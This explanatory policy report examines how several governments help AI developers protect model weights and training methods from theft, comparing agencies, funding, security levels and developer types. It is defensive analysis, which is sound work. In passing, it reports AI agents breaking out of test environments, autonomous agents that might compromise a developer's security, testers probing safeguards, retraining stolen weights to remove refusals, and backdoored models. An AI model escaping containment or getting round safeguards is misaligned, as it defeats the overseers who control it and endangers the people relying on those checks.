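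Some of the guidance is international. In November 2023 Britain's NCSC and the American cyber agency CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies in 16 other countries, including Israel, France, Canada, South Korea and Japan, endorsed. The guidelines tell developers to protect a model from anyone who copies its weights or reconstructs it by sending it queries. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a more specific guide, which advises developers to keep weights in separate, tightly restricted storage. Both guides are voluntary.

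Britain has also tried to turn such advice into a standard. In 2024 its science department, DSIT, consulted on a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI and received 123 responses. It published the code in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI issued a technical specification based on it that April. A bank that buys an AI service can cite the specification in its contract, which may influence a small developer more than the code itself.

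### The UK programme on secure AI infrastructure

Britain has gone further than guidance by setting up a research programme on protecting model weights, which DSIT, the AI Security Institute and the NCSC run jointly. DSIT confirmed that they had set it up in its January 2026 progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). On 29 January, in the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), the three bodies asked AI developers, data centre operators, chip makers and universities for ideas.

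This was a call for information and offered no money. Respondents had until 28 February to send up to five pages on the threats they worried about and the technologies that might help. The government asked how mature each technology was, how much it would slow a system down, and whether developers could add it to existing data centres or would have to build it in from the start. It also asked who would pay for better security, which suggests officials were unsure whether there was a market for it.

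The programme may explore eight areas. Two of them concern how to stop a copy of the weights from leaving.

*Cross-domain solutions* are devices that control what passes between a more trusted network and a less trusted one. Governments already use them to protect secret networks. At our 40-person start-up, such a device could let the model's written answers reach customers while blocking anything that looks like a file of weights. It is hard to do this fast enough for a busy AI service with off-the-shelf equipment.

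Even a simple limit on speed helps. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in

16 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

If the connection carried only 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, which gives the start-up a much better chance of noticing.

*Digital rights management* resembles the technology that stops people from copying streamed films. The start-up would encrypt its weights so that only approved machines could unlock them, and a thief who copied the file could not use it. The same methods could confirm that a machine is running the weights the start-up approved and not an altered version.

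Three more areas concern the machines that run the model, which matters to a start-up that leases its servers and can't watch them.

- *Trusted computing* lets a server prove that nobody has tampered with it. The server checks its own hardware and software when it starts, then sends evidence of the result to another machine, which releases the key to the weights only if everything is in order.
- *Confidential computing* uses hardware to protect data while a chip is working on it, so that even the landlord's administrators cannot read it. Attackers can sometimes get around this by studying side effects such as timing or power use, and the programme wants better resistance to these attacks.
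- *Advanced cryptography* includes ways to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. This would be an excellent defence if it were practical, but it is still far too slow for most work with large models.

Two of the programme's areas would help the start-up notice an intruder. AI chips exchange data over very fast internal links that ordinary network monitoring doesn't cover, so someone who has broken into one server might move to the next unnoticed. The programme aims to monitor those links. It also aims to combine records from the chips, the software and any AI agents with access, so that investigators can work out what an intruder took. Otherwise, the start-up would have to guess whether the intruder had copied the weights.

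The last area covers what a model's answers reveal, whether to a rival copying the model by distillation or to someone trying to recover private training data.

This list is sensible for protecting files and machines, but it leaves out personnel security. None of the eight areas covers how to check a new administrator or stop a researcher from describing training methods to a friendly stranger, and NPSA, which advises on both, isn't one of the three partners. The government did ask about one newer kind of insider threat, autonomous AI agents whose actions might compromise a developer's security.

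The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Response to Call for Information* (2026) is one of the few public replies. The consortium, an industry group, argued that AI security had to move beyond controls at the edge of a network. This is reasonable, since an intruder with a former contractor's working password can get past those controls, but the group exists to promote confidential computing, one of the technologies on the list.

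The UK government said the responses would shape pilots in a controlled environment. It does not seem to have announced a pilot, a budget for the programme or a summary of the responses since, and its notice still had no update in May. The work may be continuing without public announcements, which would be normal for anything involving the NCSC, but developers could not use any of it yet.

### Related money

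The nearest public funding is an £18 million hardware security programme, which the UK government announced in June in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). It will support work on problems such as memory flaws, which let an attacker make a program read or change data it should not touch. CHERI, a British-developed processor technology, can prevent many of these flaws by restricting which parts of memory each piece of a program can reach. This could make AI servers harder to break into, but the government did not describe the money as part of the secure infrastructure programme. It is also less than 2% of a £1.1 billion plan that is mostly about building a chip industry.

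HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £415 million for AI security in the October budget, but no item is specifically for protecting developers' weights. The total includes £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, and the rest is for the Cyber Shield and the new vulnerability centre. The Cyber Shield money includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cyber security companies, but they would receive it for building defences for others.

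Another British scheme, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), has been running since 2024. It is a partnership between government, universities and industry. According to Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups*, it works with start-ups on checking where AI components come from and whether anyone has tampered with a model. This matters to developers that build on downloaded models, which may contain hidden backdoors. LASR, too, mostly helps companies that sell security, though developers may later buy their products.

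### What the AI Security Institute does

The AI Security Institute mainly tests AI companies' models, though its name suggests that it guards the companies. It examines leading models before and after release, looks for ways around their safeguards, and gives developers the results so that they can improve those safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. For example, a tester might try to persuade a model to help with a cyber attack when it should refuse. Testers don't usually examine who can copy the model's weights.

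The government gave the Institute £240 million in its 2025 spending review, before the extra £120 million this October. The Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and companies have given it unusual access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* explains that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with the Institute and its American counterpart to strengthen safeguards. When Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, the Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

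Better safeguards do little to reduce the harm from a theft, because they rely on customers reaching the model through the developer's service. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, often quite cheaply, and run it unmonitored. The value of the Institute's work on safeguards therefore depends on someone else keeping the weights secure. The Institute contributes to that security through the joint research programme. It also tests how much a model could help an attacker, which gives the developer an idea of how much protection the model needs.

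The UK's AI Security Institute can test only the models that companies share with it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the Institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. In November a House of Commons committee pointed out that the Institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models.

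*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety, including the lack of powers to demand access to models, require incident reports and halt a release. None of the ten is about the theft of model weights. The closest is the lack of controls on how companies train and contain models before release, which the committee raised in response to AI agents that had broken out of test environments. Some containment measures, such as restricting what can leave a network, would also hinder a thief.

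The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and he read two passages of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Institute warned in those passages that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, but neither passage is about spies stealing a model.

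Burnham then set out four principles: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification, and AI for good. The last came closest to addressing the security of model weights, because he said that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors and keep them from bad ones. A developer can't do that if a foreign intelligence service can copy its files. But Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation, and they do not yet give developers any help or duties. Independent verification might add to the risk of espionage, since he suggested placing outside experts inside AI companies, and each expert would be another person with access who had to be vetted.

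### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

On 13 October 2026 McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. He said its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities" (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and state threats. McCallum said the new centre would give the government a single view of the danger, where departments might otherwise offer competing views.

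The centre therefore serves ministers and officials, and a developer cannot call it to ask whether a foreign service is interested in its model. McCallum's examples were drones, propaganda, biological weapons and terrorists who try to use AI to plan attacks, which are all dangers from AI rather than to the companies that make it.

It could still help developers indirectly. In his evidence on 30 November, Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the NCSC that month than in the previous six months combined. He gave no numbers, and victims may have become quicker to suspect AI. A centre with access to both the NCSC's cases and the Institute's tests is well placed to find out whether such attacks have really increased, and NPSA and the NCSC could pass the answer on to companies. The terrorism centre sets a national threat level that the government publishes,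 but there is no equivalent for the theft of AI technology.

### A British model on a public supercomputer

The state also gives some developers computing power. In April 2026 the UK government awarded Cosine, a London start-up that makes AI coding tools, 500,000 hours of GPU time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so the award equals about four days' use of the whole machine.

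Cosine is using it to train a model, Lumen Sovereign, that it aims to deliver in late 2026. Its partners on the project include BAE Systems, BT and several banks, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. A foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from a coding model shaped by defence companies and banks, especially if it found the model's weaknesses before those firms started using it.

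While Cosine trains on Isambard-AI, a university supercomputer, the security of its weights depends partly on the people who run the machine. The government does not seem to have published any security conditions attached to the award, so it is hard to tell how well this publicly funded model is protected.

### France, Israel and Canada

In January 2025, France created INESIA, an institute that, like its British counterpart, concentrates on evaluating AI systems and on research. Its members include ANSSI, the national cyber agency, and research and testing bodies. ANSSI has also published a guide to securing generative AI, which advises organisations to keep training, deployment and everyday use in separate technical environments. Neither the institute nor the guide is a service for protecting a particular company's weights.

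The Paris developer Mistral is also connected to the state through a framework agreement that the armed forces ministry announced in January 2026. The agreement gives the French military access to Mistral's models, running on infrastructure under French control. If Mistral works on classified projects, the state would normally vet the staff involved and inspect their workplaces. Mistral may also be on one of the state's classified lists of companies to protect, or have a restricted zone, but neither would be public.

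Israel does not seem to have a public programme for protecting AI developers. AI21 Labs, a developer in Tel Aviv, can call the INCD's hotline and read its guidance like any other company. It might also become an essential organisation under the cyber bill because it sells AI as a service. Safe Superintelligence, an American company with an office in Tel Aviv, might not qualify on the same grounds while it only does research.

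Safe Superintelligence appears to take its own precautions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the company asked job candidates to leave their phones in a container that blocks radio signals before entering its offices. NPSA might suggest such a measure to a British firm, but in Israel the company probably had to come up with it alone or hire someone to do so.

In December 2024 Canada's federal government promised up to 240 million Canadian dollars to help the country's main AI developer, Toronto-based Cohere, buy computing power from a new Canadian data centre. Officials presented the funding mainly as a way to keep the industry in Canada, and they do not seem to have published any requirement to protect model weights. The government could easily ask for one, since it is helping to pay for the computing power.

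Canada also launched an AI safety institute in November 2024, with a budget of 50 million dollars over five years, which funds research on the risks of advanced AI. For its own security, Cohere would turn to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security for technical advice and to CSIS for warnings about spies. CSIS may well have briefed Cohere already. CSIS, Shin Bet and France's DGSI don't publish the names of the companies they talk to, so developers in these countries may be receiving help even without a public programme.

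### South Korea and Japan

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models and helped them with computing, data and staff. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage passed the first evaluation in January 2026. All three have published the weights of models they built for the project, but a rival could still want the training methods, the data or the next model.

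South Korea's National Intelligence Service can warn the teams about spies, but the teams probably don't have the security duties of firms that hold a national core technology. The country's new AI law, in force since January 2026, covers safety and transparency rather than theft.

SK Telecom's experience suggests that belonging to a national team does not guarantee good security. In April 2025 the company discovered that attackers had taken the SIM card data of more than 20 million customers. The government investigated and ordered improvements because SK Telecom runs a telephone network. Upstage doesn't run one, so it would not face the same scrutiny if someone stole its training methods.

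Japan supports its developers mostly with computing power. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company known for combining and improving existing models, was among the first to receive help from the industry ministry's GENIAC programme in 2024. Japan's AI safety institute, founded that year, publishes guides on evaluating models and testing them with simulated attacks. The guides help developers learn how their products might fail, but are less useful for finding out whether a new employee works for a foreign state. The country's 2025 law on active cyber defence gives the government new powers to detect and disrupt attacks, but its duties fall on infrastructure operators, and it is unclear whether Sakana AI would count as one.

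### Where developers keep their weights

A government can most easily help with people and buildings on its own territory, so where a developer keeps its weights matters. The table shows what is publicly known about the main developers.

| Developer | Parent or headquarters | Where it trains models and keeps weights | Has it published the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, London | Alphabet, California | Google's data centres in several places; exact sites not public | Not for Gemini; yes for the smaller Gemma models |
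| OpenAI's London office | OpenAI, California | Mainly American data centres; full list not public | Not for its leading models; yes for gpt-oss |
| Anthropic's London office | Anthropic, California | Mainly American data centres, many of them run by cloud companies | No |
| Mistral | Paris | A data centre near Paris and rented capacity; full list not public | Yes for Large 4; not for some commercial models |
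| Cohere | Toronto | Partly in Canada; full list not public | For some models |
| Safe Superintelligence's Tel Aviv office | Safe Superintelligence, United States | Uses Google's AI chips; sites not public | No |
| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | South Korea | Mainly South Korea | Yes for models in the national project |
| Sakana AI | Tokyo | Not public | For some models |
| Cosine | London | Isambard-AI, Bristol, for Lumen Sovereign | No plan announced |

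The table shows why Britain has difficulty protecting the most valuable models that people in London work on. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, but its parent company is in California and it trains its models across Google's data centres. The Commons committee noted that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction. NPSA can advise DeepMind on screening a researcher in London but has no say over physical security at a data centre in Oregon.

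The London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic are still worth attacking, because a researcher there may be able to reach systems in the United States. A spy who recruits that researcher or takes over their laptop might not need to go near the building that holds the weights. The spy's access would depend on what the company lets its London staff do, which neither company has described in detail.

The weights of a deployed model are also usually stored in several places, because each data centre that runs the model needs a copy. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's models from data centres in several European countries. A country may therefore contain copies of an American developer's weights even if the developer trains no models there.

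In October 2026 Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, so a foreign intelligence service can download them for free. The service could still steal an unreleased model, or recruit someone who worked on Large 4 to learn how Mistral trained it. It could also try to alter the weights before Mistral published them, and everyone who downloaded the model would then receive the altered version. An open-weight developer therefore has to be very sure that nobody has altered the weights it publishes.

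## Which arrangement suits which AI developer

An American company's London office, a Canadian developer that keeps its weights secret and a French developer that publishes its weights need different kinds of help, because they have different things to lose and keep them in different places. Five tests can show which kind suits which developer.

### Five tests

Start with insiders. An arrangement fails this test if it only watches networks, or if it checks people only before they join.

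Speed matters because a thief can copy two terabytes of weights over a fast connection in about 27 minutes. An agency that needs a day to respond can help investigate the theft but is too late to stop it. An arrangement can also take too long to set up. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the task force behind the draft SL5 standard wants developers to be able to switch to the top security level within six months of deciding to. That is possible only if they arrange the buildings and hardware years earlier.

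Reach means having some power, or at least a useful contact, where the weights are. A government without reach can't make up for that by being fast or trustworthy, though it can still help with the people on its own territory.

The test of trust is whether the firm would call the agency on the day it found an intruder. Outsiders can't measure this directly, but they can ask what the agency might do with the report, such as fine the firm, exploit the security flaw for its own purposes, or tell a ministry that owns shares in the firm.

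The firm should pay to protect its own profits, and the public should pay for the extra protection that others receive. The imaginary security measure described earlier cost £8 million but was worth only £5 million to the firm. A grant of slightly more than £3 million would persuade the firm to buy it, so a grant of £8 million would waste nearly £5 million of public money.

The tests can conflict. For example, a power to fine careless firms may improve their security but discourage them from asking for help. Because of such conflicts, a total score across the tests would look more precise than it is.

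### One theft in four countries

Suppose our 40-person start-up keeps its weights secret in a rented data centre in its home country and does no defence work. A foreign intelligence service recruits one of its engineers, who reveals which outside IT company can log in to the start-up's servers. The service breaks into the IT company, uses that company's access to get into the servers, finds the weights and starts to copy them.

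The table shows what the authorities could do if they found out about the recruitment and the break-in, depending on which of four cities the start-up is in.

| City | When the service recruits the engineer | When it enters through the IT company |
|---|---|---|
| London | MI5 can investigate and may brief the start-up | The NCSC can send a warning and, in a serious case, advise |
| Tel Aviv | Shin Bet can investigate | The INCD can warn the start-up, and its response team can help |
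| Paris | The DGSI can investigate; in a restricted zone, the ministry can withdraw the engineer's access | ANSSI can warn and advise; in a restricted zone, the IT company's staff need approval to connect |
| Seoul | The National Intelligence Service can warn the start-up and pass the case to the police | The Korea Internet & Security Agency, which handles attacks on private companies, can help investigate |

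A security service would probably notice the recruitment only if it was already watching the recruiter. Otherwise the start-up has to notice that the engineer has begun asking about systems she doesn't work on. A start-up in London could at least have followed NPSA's advice and given her colleagues a way to report this. France has the most direct remedy, because the ministry can take away her access without waiting for a criminal case, provided the start-up already has a restricted zone.

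The break-in begins at the IT company, so an early warning may go to that company instead of the start-up. Britain's cyber bill would require a medium-sized or large IT company to report a serious incident within 24 hours and then tell the customers who were probably harmed. Israel's bill would let officials order such a company to contain a severe attack. The French approval rules would not stop this intruder, because the intruder is using approved people's accounts. In all four cities, the start-up has to choose the IT company, limit its access and cut it off when something looks wrong.

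Once the intruder is searching for the weights, the agencies can see very little, because none of them monitors an ordinary start-up's servers. The start-up's own rules matter most here. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorised people to approve any critical operation on a protected model. The foreign service would then have to recruit a second employee or find a technical way around the rule. If each employee it approached had a 20% chance of reporting the approach (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of two did so would be

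1 − 0.8² = 36%

A thief could finish copying a start-up's data in 27 minutes. The start-up could call Israel's hotline at any hour, but it would still have to describe its network to a responder who didn't know it before anyone could act.

If the start-up had limited the connection to ten megabits a second, copying the file would take more than 18 days. If a warning arrived after three days, the thief would have only about a sixth of the model, which is not much use. So whether the agencies can help at this stage depends largely on how the start-up designed its network.

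After a theft, the authorities in all four countries can look for the culprits and warn the IT company's other customers, but they can't take back the stolen copy. South Korea's long sentences for leaking core technology might deter some engineers, but they probably wouldn't apply here, since general-purpose AI models don't seem to be on the list of core technologies.

Of the four states, France protects best against insiders, provided the start-up has a restricted zone. Britain is probably best at turning secret intelligence into warnings, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ. Both advantages apply before an intruder reaches the model weights.

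### An American group's office abroad

The weights that Google DeepMind's London staff work on may be in Oregon, where British agencies have no jurisdiction. But if a foreign intelligence service approaches a researcher in London, MI5 operates there and is better placed than the FBI to notice. The London office therefore needs briefings on recruiters and advice on screening staff from British agencies, while the parent company can run the networks to American standards.

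A separate set of British technical rules for these networks would mostly add paperwork, because American agencies are already working on the subject. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from NIST, the US standards agency, examines the threats to these sites and the gaps in their security. The draft SL5 standard, which already uses NIST's controls, would let a remote office join the protected network only if it met the same building rules as the main site. A group might decide that it was cheaper to keep its London researchers away from the weights altogether, which would also give spies less reason to recruit them.

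The two governments' demands may conflict, however. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners, wherever they were, access to its two most powerful models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). A rule this broad could presumably lock British researchers out of their own employer's models. Britain can't overrule Washington, but the two governments could agree in advance who warns the company about a spy and who leads the investigation.

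This kind of developer has the weakest claim to public money. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, makes more than $100 billion a year in profit and can pay for its own security. If the state offered staff checks that no private company could carry out, it could charge Alphabet the cost of those checks.

### A national developer with secret weights

The case for a close arrangement with the state is much stronger when a developer keeps both its weights and its staff at home. Such a developer may also depend on the government for computing power, as Cosine does in Britain, so the government can attach conditions. A good agreement would include:

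- background checks on the few people who can copy the weights
- test attacks by the state's own specialists
- a plan for emergencies, including which servers officials may ask the developer to disconnect
- money that the state pays only after an independent tester has confirmed the improvements

The background checks could use only selected parts of the security clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, as *AI Security Priorities* suggests. This would fill the gap in Britain, where a purely commercial developer can't normally have its staff vetted, but ministers would have to approve the use of MI5's information for this. France's restricted zones already provide something similar, though without money or test attacks.

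*AI Security Priorities* also argues that government agencies can imitate attacks that commercial testers can't. That seems right, but a test by GCHQ would show GCHQ how to break into the developer. A developer with foreign government customers might reasonably prefer a commercial tester, even a less capable one.

State control is a more serious worry. The investment arm of Britain's Sovereign AI programme has an option to take part in Cosine's next funding round, according to Tarre. The British state could become Cosine's funder, part-owner and security adviser at once. A bad security report might then affect the price the state pays for its shares, so Cosine would have a reason to hide its weaknesses. The agency should keep its findings from the officials who decide on investments. *AI Security Priorities* recommends written rules on who decides what, with independent audits, possibly by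 a joint board of government and industry. The developer should also be able to leave the arrangement if it gives notice and repays any money it hasn't yet earned.

### A developer that publishes its weights

An open-weight developer such as Mistral does not need to guard copies of its published models, but it still has to protect its training methods, its next model and the integrity of each release.

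A cap on bandwidth won't protect training methods, since a researcher could explain some of them in a half-hour call. In a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held with security specialists, participants consistently named human spying as the highest-priority threat. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each person knows only the part of the work they need. At level 2 this can be as simple as not sharing sensitive results with the whole company. Level 4 brings strict travel policies, publication reviews, and searches as people leave secure rooms. Level 5 might require researchers to live on site. A company that attracts people by letting them publish would struggle to hire under the rules of levels 4 and 5.

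The secrets may not need to last long. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to the same study. On that trend, a secret method that halves the computing needed equals about eight months of ordinary progress, and one that cuts it to a quarter equals about sixteen. Some discoveries will matter for longer, but for most methods a developer can gain a good deal by delaying a rival for a year, which is much easier than keeping a secret permanently.

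Advice and private briefings therefore suit this developer better than binding rules for storing weights. The Dutch AIVD's talks with companies at risk are a reasonable example to follow. In France, a small restricted zone could protect an unreleased model and be lifted when the company no longer needed it. The developer should also sign its published weights cryptographically, so users can check that their copy is genuine. A signature won't reveal changes an attacker made before the developer signed the file, so the training servers need protection even when the finished model will be free to download.

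### A start-up on a foreign cloud

A start-up that rents servers from an American cloud company may not know exactly where its model weights are stored, and its own government can't inspect the building or order the cloud company to do anything. But a large cloud company usually protects its buildings far better than a 40-person start-up could, so the start-up's own accounts are likely to be the weakest point.

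The University of Surrey notes that the attacks documented so far have exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services that firms had left open to the internet. AI makes it cheaper to look for such faults. According to the same announcement, the NCSC reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network, for about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had made almost no progress.

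Free or cheap help with basic security is probably the best use of public money for such a start-up. Britain offered small AI companies funded help with the Cyber Essentials certificate until late March 2025, when Innovate UK's *NCSC Funded Cyber Essentials Programme* closed to emerging technology companies. The current discount on the certificate and the £2,500 Security Review grants partly replace that help.

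The start-up's contract with the cloud company can partly make up for its government's lack of reach. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, calls on Western countries to develop a security standard for AI data centres. A start-up in Tel Aviv could require a cloud company in Virginia to meet such a standard and report a break-in within a day, without help from the Israeli state. A small customer has little bargaining power with a giant cloud company, but a government could negotiate on behalf of all its start-ups, perhaps as part of its own cloud purchases.

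The start-up could also encrypt its weights and keep the keys in its home country, releasing them only after checking that the servers haven't been tampered with. This makes it harder for the server provider's staff to steal the weights, but a foreign government could still order the provider to cut off the service, so the start-up needs an encrypted backup elsewhere. Once a foreign state would put some effort into getting the model, the start-up should consider moving the weights home, where its government can do more to help.

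### What the highest security would cost

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 paper about the United States, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, estimated that full-scale AI facilities at the top security level would cost tens of billions of dollars. The support that governments outside the United States now offer is tiny by comparison.

| What the money is for | Amount |
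|---|---|
| Full-scale SL5 facilities in the US | Tens of billions of dollars |
| UK Sovereign AI programme | £500 million |
| Canadian help with Cohere's computing | Up to 240 million Canadian dollars |
| UK cyber resilience package, over three years | £90 million |
| UK AI hardware security programme | £18 million |
| UK grants for up to 1,000 Security Reviews | £2.5 million |

Even if "tens of billions" means only $20 billion, that is about £15 billion at $1.30 to the pound. Britain's whole Sovereign AI budget would cover about 3% of that, and most of the budget is for purposes other than security. The grants for Security Reviews equal about one six-thousandth of the £15 billion.

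However, this comparison exaggerates the cost of security. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, puts the capital cost of an ordinary one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. Much of Nevo's estimate presumably covers chips and buildings that a developer would need anyway. Neither work gives the more useful figure, which is how much the extra security adds.

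A mid-sized country also doesn't need to protect a gigawatt of computing. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that Cosine is using. Suppose that top-level security added 10% to the price of such a machine:

£225 million × 10% = £22.5 million

That is more than the government's hardware security programme but less than 5% of the Sovereign AI budget. The 10% is a guess, and the share could be much higher at a small site, because the cost of guards and shielded rooms doesn't fall in proportion to the number of chips. Even at 50%, the extra cost would be about £113 million. A rich country could afford that for one developer, but not for every developer that asked.

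So it would make sense for a government to build one small, very secure site for several national developers to share. Nevo proposes something similar on an American scale, starting with small pilot facilities that run finished models and could take in a model in an emergency. RAND's August 2026 design for such facilities would protect them partly with devices that let data flow in only one direction. A developer would still need somewhere else to train its models.

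Money also can't shorten all the work. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that leading developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years with active help from the state. Counting from the paper's publication in July 2026, that means mid-2031 at the earliest, which is later than the SL5 task force's goal of 2028 or 2029. The task force's dates may be earlier because goals tend to be more optimistic than forecasts.

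### Advice for capable firms

The British government mostly leaves companies to decide how to protect themselves. For the United States, The Cipher Brief's article proposes detailed voluntary guidelines, classified and unclassified briefings, and a lead agency to provide security services to AI developers. According to the article, the companies can't manage alone, but its proposals would help them without imposing requirements.

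The argument that states should only advise firms assumes that capable firms understand their systems better than officials do, have the money and motive to protect them, and mainly lack information.

Firms do understand their own systems better, but they may misjudge who is attacking them. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but an intelligence agency could have checked that judgment against its own records on the attacker.

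The largest developers have enough money for security, but their motive is weaker. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a way into an AI system for use in a future war. The company loses no profit while peace lasts, so it has little financial reason to look for the hidden access. Some firms have also neglected simpler measures. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware, which would not meet RAND's SL2. The talk is undated, so practice may have improved since then.

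Advice seems sufficient for an American group's local office, an open-weight developer and most start-ups that use a foreign cloud, provided that a security service also briefs them privately. For a national developer with valuable secret weights, advice alone relies too much on the firm's own motivation to protect them.

### Direct defence by the state

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) criticises the American government's light-touch approach and warns that secure data centres take years to build. Nevo would involve the state more directly, with the government owning the SL5 facilities and running them with private partners. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems with realistic attacks.

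This position holds only if a theft would be a serious national loss, the state has defences that firms can't buy, and officials can run those defences without crippling the developer.

The newer a stolen model is, the greater the loss. *Sovereign by necessity* estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026, and argues that a determined state can always build last year's model. A thief therefore gains time, and perhaps not much. Direct defence makes sense for the newest models with serious military uses, but little sense for older ones.

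The state can contribute counterintelligence, which firms can't buy. But IAPS notes that foreign attackers often get into high-security government systems too. If officials took over a developer's defence, the developer would inherit the state's weaknesses and have more insiders to guard against.

The most doubtful assumption is that agencies have enough skilled people. The National Audit Office found that one in three cyber security roles in the British government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker in 2023–24. AI companies also pay far more than most agencies can. However, each country outside the United States has only a few developers that would need this help. The AI Security Institute has offered technical staff up to about £145,000 a year. Ten specialists on that salary would cost about £1.45 million a year before overheads, which is less than the planned grants for Security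 Reviews. Ten people couldn't defend several developers around the clock, but they could know each one well enough to test its defences and advise it during an attack.

Strong security also hinders research. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that security strong enough to stop state theft would slow both safety research and work on more capable models "a lot". In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage accepts that stopping state theft is very hard but thinks it is sometimes worth the effort, particularly for model weights. If the strictest rules applied only to the servers that hold the weights, most researchers could work normally. Researchers who study the inside of a model would be hindered most, because they need direct access to the weights.

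Most governments outside the United States also face a practical limit because the leading developers keep most of their weights elsewhere. Such a government could directly help a national developer during an attack, but it shouldn't take over the developer's network. A government that controls access to a model's weights can also decide who uses the model, as American controls on Anthropic's models showed even without government ownership.

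### Binding standards and public money

*AI Security Priorities* proposes letting governments encourage companies to adopt expensive security measures, compel them where necessary, and share the cost. IAPS supports public funding for research and a common standard, which it sees mainly as a condition for government purchases and exports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that national rules could include approval in advance and reports on how companies use their data centres.

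This approach assumes that firms would spend too little on security without rules, that officials can write and enforce good rules, and that public money would buy protection that firms wouldn't otherwise buy.

Rules that cover all competing developers have an advantage over advice, because a careful developer no longer falls behind careless rivals. A British rule wouldn't cover competitors in California. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* also explores a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which could address this problem if Washington agreed. RAND found that regulators in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care had used both rewards and penalties because they believed market forces were not enough. This shows that governments have tried the approach before, but the regulators' belief is not evidence that markets had failed.

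As with cyber laws in general, officials know enough to require basic security but not the highest levels. For example, a rule against keeping model weights on laptops would be easy to write and check. SL5, the highest security level, should remain voluntary, with public money for developers that try to reach it.

Somebody would also have to check compliance. The draft SL5 standard lets a company's own chief security officer approve its buildings, which makes sense for a private standard but not for a legal one. In Britain, NPSA could do this if it had enough staff, or it could approve private inspectors, though they have their own interests. *AI Security Priorities* has twelve authors, three of whom work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. It discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias, but a government should still seek other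 opinions before it makes such assessments compulsory.

Grants could easily pay rich companies for things they had already planned to do. Paying only for verified improvements above the legal minimum would reduce this risk, as would funding a shared site instead of adding to a company's security budget. *AI Security Priorities* also suggests promising to buy services from developers that reach a certain security level. This costs nothing extra if the government was going to buy an AI service anyway.

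Of the four kinds of developer, a national developer with secret weights has the most to gain from this combination of basic rules and optional public money. Its government has jurisdiction over the weights, and a theft could do much more damage than the company itself would suffer. The same basic rules, but not the grants, could apply to a foreign group that keeps important weights in the country.

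Some developers might threaten to leave the country. A 40-person company can move more easily than a factory, although it would lose any public computing power tied to the agreement, and a rule against keeping weights on laptops is little reason to move. Tougher rules would make the threat more credible. But a developer that moved to California to escape state control would come under the government that restricted access to Anthropic's models around the world in June 2026.
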